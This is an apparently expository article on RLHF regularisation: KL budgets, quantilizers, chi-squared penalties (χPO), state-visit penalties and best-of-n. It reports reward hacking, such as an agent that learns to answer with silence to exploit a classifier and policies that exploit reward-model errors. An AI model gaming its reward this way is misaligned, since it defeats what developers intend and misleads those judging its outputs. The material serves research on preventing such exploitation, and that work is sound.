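With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The first few silences used much of the budget, but after them Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so each additional empty turn added almost nothing to the KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more turns into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small for all of these changes, but the agent's behavior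 shifted in the same direction.

In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo picked the untrained Mixtral over the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time, and over the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, silence stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. A low divergence per token therefore gives little assurance in a long conversation, because switching to a new behaviour adds to the total divergence only once.

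With a budget of 10 nats, a policy could always write the kind of conversation that Mixtral produces once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the model of people. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer a predictor into simple, inhuman behaviour with a small KL divergence. It does not show that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, as the theory also requires, and the rude behaviour it produced is far from catastrophic.

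### Whether a quantilizer would escape

A quantilizer over the same predictor would have the same problem, although a moderate q would reduce it more than a KL limit does. The proof shows that the reward-seeking policy's density ratio never exceeds 2^Δ, so with Δ = 20, a quantilizer with q below one in a million can follow that policy all the time. If q is 0.01 and the predictor gives such behaviour a probability of one in a million, the quantilizer shows it in at most one in 10,000 lifetimes. A KL limit of just 1 nat would allow it in nearly one in ten.

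Still, the guarantee is weaker than it appears when the base distribution is a model of people rather than people themselves. A 0.01-quantilizer makes any behavior at most 100 times as likely as it is in the base distribution, so if people never behave a certain way, a quantilizer over people never will either. But a model of people may give that behavior some probability because its training data didn't rule it out, and the quantilizer can multiply that probability by up to 100.

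Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that is still plausible. Suppose there are two possible actions, and three plausible hypotheses give the first action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and the second 0.7, 0.8 and 1. The predictor gives the first action 0 and the second 0.7. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it requests help from a person.

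If the true description of people is in the set, the cautious predictor never gives an action more probability than people do. A limit on the KL divergence from the predictor is then at least as strict as the same limit on the divergence from people. The predictor also works for a quantilizer, because a cap of 1/q times its probability for an action is at most 1/q times the human probability. The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to stop and ask, though Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that it does so less and less often. When they wrote, nobody knew how to compute such a predictor for a language model, and they were reluctant to substitute a small collection of models where catastrophes are possible.

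### Chi-squared divergence

Other researchers have kept the reference policy and changed the measure of distance. Their usual choice is the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π, ρ) = Σ ρ(y) [π(y)/ρ(y) − 1]²,

which equals the average density ratio over the policy's own outputs, minus 1. It is the Rényi divergence of order 2 in another form, since that divergence is log(1 + χ²). It therefore lies between the two rules in this comparison:

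KL(π, ρ) ≤ log(1 + χ²(π, ρ)) ≤ log(largest density ratio).

In terms of χ², a slightly tighter version of the earlier order-2 cost bound is

E_π[c] ≤ E_ρ[c] + √χ² · (standard deviation of c under ρ).

This is why the order-2 limit in the earlier comparison allowed a one-in-a-million output far less probability than a KL limit did, but far more than a ratio cap did.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that trains directly on comparisons. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO's code, replacing the logarithm of the density ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. If rewards span a range R, the largest ratio at the optimum is then at most about 1 + R/β, whereas with the KL penalty alone it can reach about exp(R/β).

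In the three-response example, the optimum under the combined penalty at β = 0.1 gives the rare response 4.5 per cent of the time. Its expected reward is 0.93 and its largest ratio is 45. The KL optimum at β = 1 has a lower expected reward, 0.77, and a higher largest ratio, 113. At β = 0.1, the KL optimum would give the rare response almost every time.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which the KL penalty fails and the combined penalty succeeds. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe answer with a true reward of 0.5. It gives an excellent answer (reward 1) and a bad answer (reward 0) 0.5 per cent of the time each, and otherwise writes filler (reward 0). A set of 100 comparisons has about a 13 per cent chance of containing neither of the two rare answers, in which case a reward model may score them the wrong way round. If it does, the KL optimum at β = 0.109 gives the bad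 answer nearly half the time, while the combined penalty gives it 2.7 per cent of the time and the safe answer 92 per cent. At any β, the KL optimum gives the safe answer at most 83 per cent of the time.

They also compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how often each method's summaries beat a baseline. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

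| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

A weak penalty makes DPO collapse but not χPO. However, χPO adds a second penalty at the same β, which would by itself keep it closer to the reference. At the usual setting, a β of 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between the two is well within the margin of error. The experiment shows that χPO is much harder to misconfigure, but does not establish whether it beats a well-tuned KL penalty.

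### Penalising the situations a policy reaches

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the same divergence by a different route. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under that policy, and let their correlation be k. Then

proxy = k · true + √(1 − k²) · noise,

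where the noise is uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average noise by at most √χ². Rearranging gives

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − k²) χ²)] / k.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, a policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward must gain at least half a standard deviation of true reward. If χ² is 4, the same proxy gain doesn't guarantee any gain in true reward. A developer can use this theorem, unlike Taylor's, to check that optimisation has helped.

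The bound applies to the states a policy visits as well as its actions. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated diabetes patient. A controller whose proxy reward includes the price of insulin learns to give slightly less insulin at each step. Every action is close to what the reference policy would do, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising the difference between the two policies' glucose levels catches this drift. Since no formula gives that difference, the researchers estimate it with a second network trained to tell the two policies' states apart.

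They tested the penalties on five tasks. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. "Visits" means the distribution of states and actions together.

| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
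| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| χ² on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

Outside the gridworld, whether the penalty applied to actions or visits mattered more than whether it used KL or chi-squared. Action and visit penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, so the last column has gaps. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations. They picked the best coefficients by true reward, which a developer cannot observe, so the results show what each penalty can achieve when tuned well.

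### Recent tests of capped sampling

Researchers have tested best-of-n on language models more than they have tested sharp-edged quantilizers. Best-of-n has a similar cap, since its density ratio never exceeds n, but it can still exploit a reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* finds that quality can fall as n grows. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a result that the loss can grow with the reward model's typical error multiplied by the square root of n.

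The chi-squared bound gives the same rate. For best-of-n, 1 + χ² is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 under the reference policy, its average error under best-of-64 could be as high as 0.57. A ratio cap therefore limits the damage a poor reward model can do but does not eliminate that damage.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies when to stop strengthening selection. It proves that, for a broad class of selection methods, as selection gets stronger, true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Because there is at most one turning point, a developer can search for the peak efficiently. The paper also proposes drawing a random number of candidates, which brings best-of-n closer to the KL optimum. Averaging the earlier bound over the number of candidates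 shows that the density ratio still cannot exceed the average number drawn.

*Privacy Without Regret* adds noise to best-of-n selection instead. Suppose the reward model's errors are normal with standard deviation s under the reference policy, and the noise has scale σ. As n grows, the average error of ordinary best-of-n increases without limit, while the average error of the noisy version approaches s²/σ. If the score is all error, the KL-optimal policy with β = σ has exactly this average error. So for normal errors, a KL penalty limits exploitation however long the search runs, whereas best-of-n limits it only by stopping at a finite n.

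*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) leaves the sampling distribution unchanged and lowers the score of any response whose reward estimate is uncertain. It therefore does not have to assume that the reward model's errors occur on unlikely responses.

### Fluent and harmful

None of these measures helps if the reference policy readily produces the harmful output. The clearest example is a GPT-2 accident in which a bug reversed both the reward and the penalty, and the model wrote fluent, sexually explicit text.

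The optimal policy in that situation is proportional to ρ exp(−r/β). The penalty depends on how far a policy moves from the reference, not on whether the move is an improvement. If scores are normally distributed, a limit of 10 nats allows the average score to rise by 4.5 standard deviations when the reward has the correct sign, and to fall by as much when the sign is wrong. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, makes the general point that when two outputs are equally likely under the reference, only the proxy reward determines which one is favored.

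A quantilizer with a moderate q would have limited the damage. If 1 per cent of the reference policy's continuations were explicit, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and a reversed score would write explicit continuations at most 10 per cent of the time. A KL-limited policy could write only explicit continuations with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference policy. But with the correct score, the same quantilizer would raise the average score by only about 1.8 standard deviations, less than half the increase that a KL divergence of 10 nats allows.

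Ziegler and colleagues suggested a remedy outside the objective, a mechanism like the andon cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. It would have let any labeller halt the training run while the researchers slept.

### When a KL penalty is enough

For ordinary RLHF, the evidence favours the penalty. In the language-model test by Laidlaw and colleagues, a well-tuned KL penalty turned a large loss of true reward into a small gain. A chi-squared penalty did little better, although its results varied less between runs. DPO with a standard β and a single epoch did as well as χPO. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light tails, which is the condition for a KL limit to give a useful bound.

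Huang and colleagues note that overoptimisation is also less severe when developers keep collecting judgments and improving the reward model, although this is expensive. Ziegler and colleagues recommended doing so in batches, as Stiennon and colleagues later did. Each batch includes the kinds of text the policy has recently learned to write, so it reveals the reward model's errors on them.

This works best against an exploit that has become common. If a policy uses a trick in one response out of a hundred, a batch of 5,000 comparisons, with two responses each, will contain about a hundred examples. The policy in the heavy-tailed example produces an extreme output only once in 100,000 responses, so the same size batch has about a 10 per cent chance of including even one.
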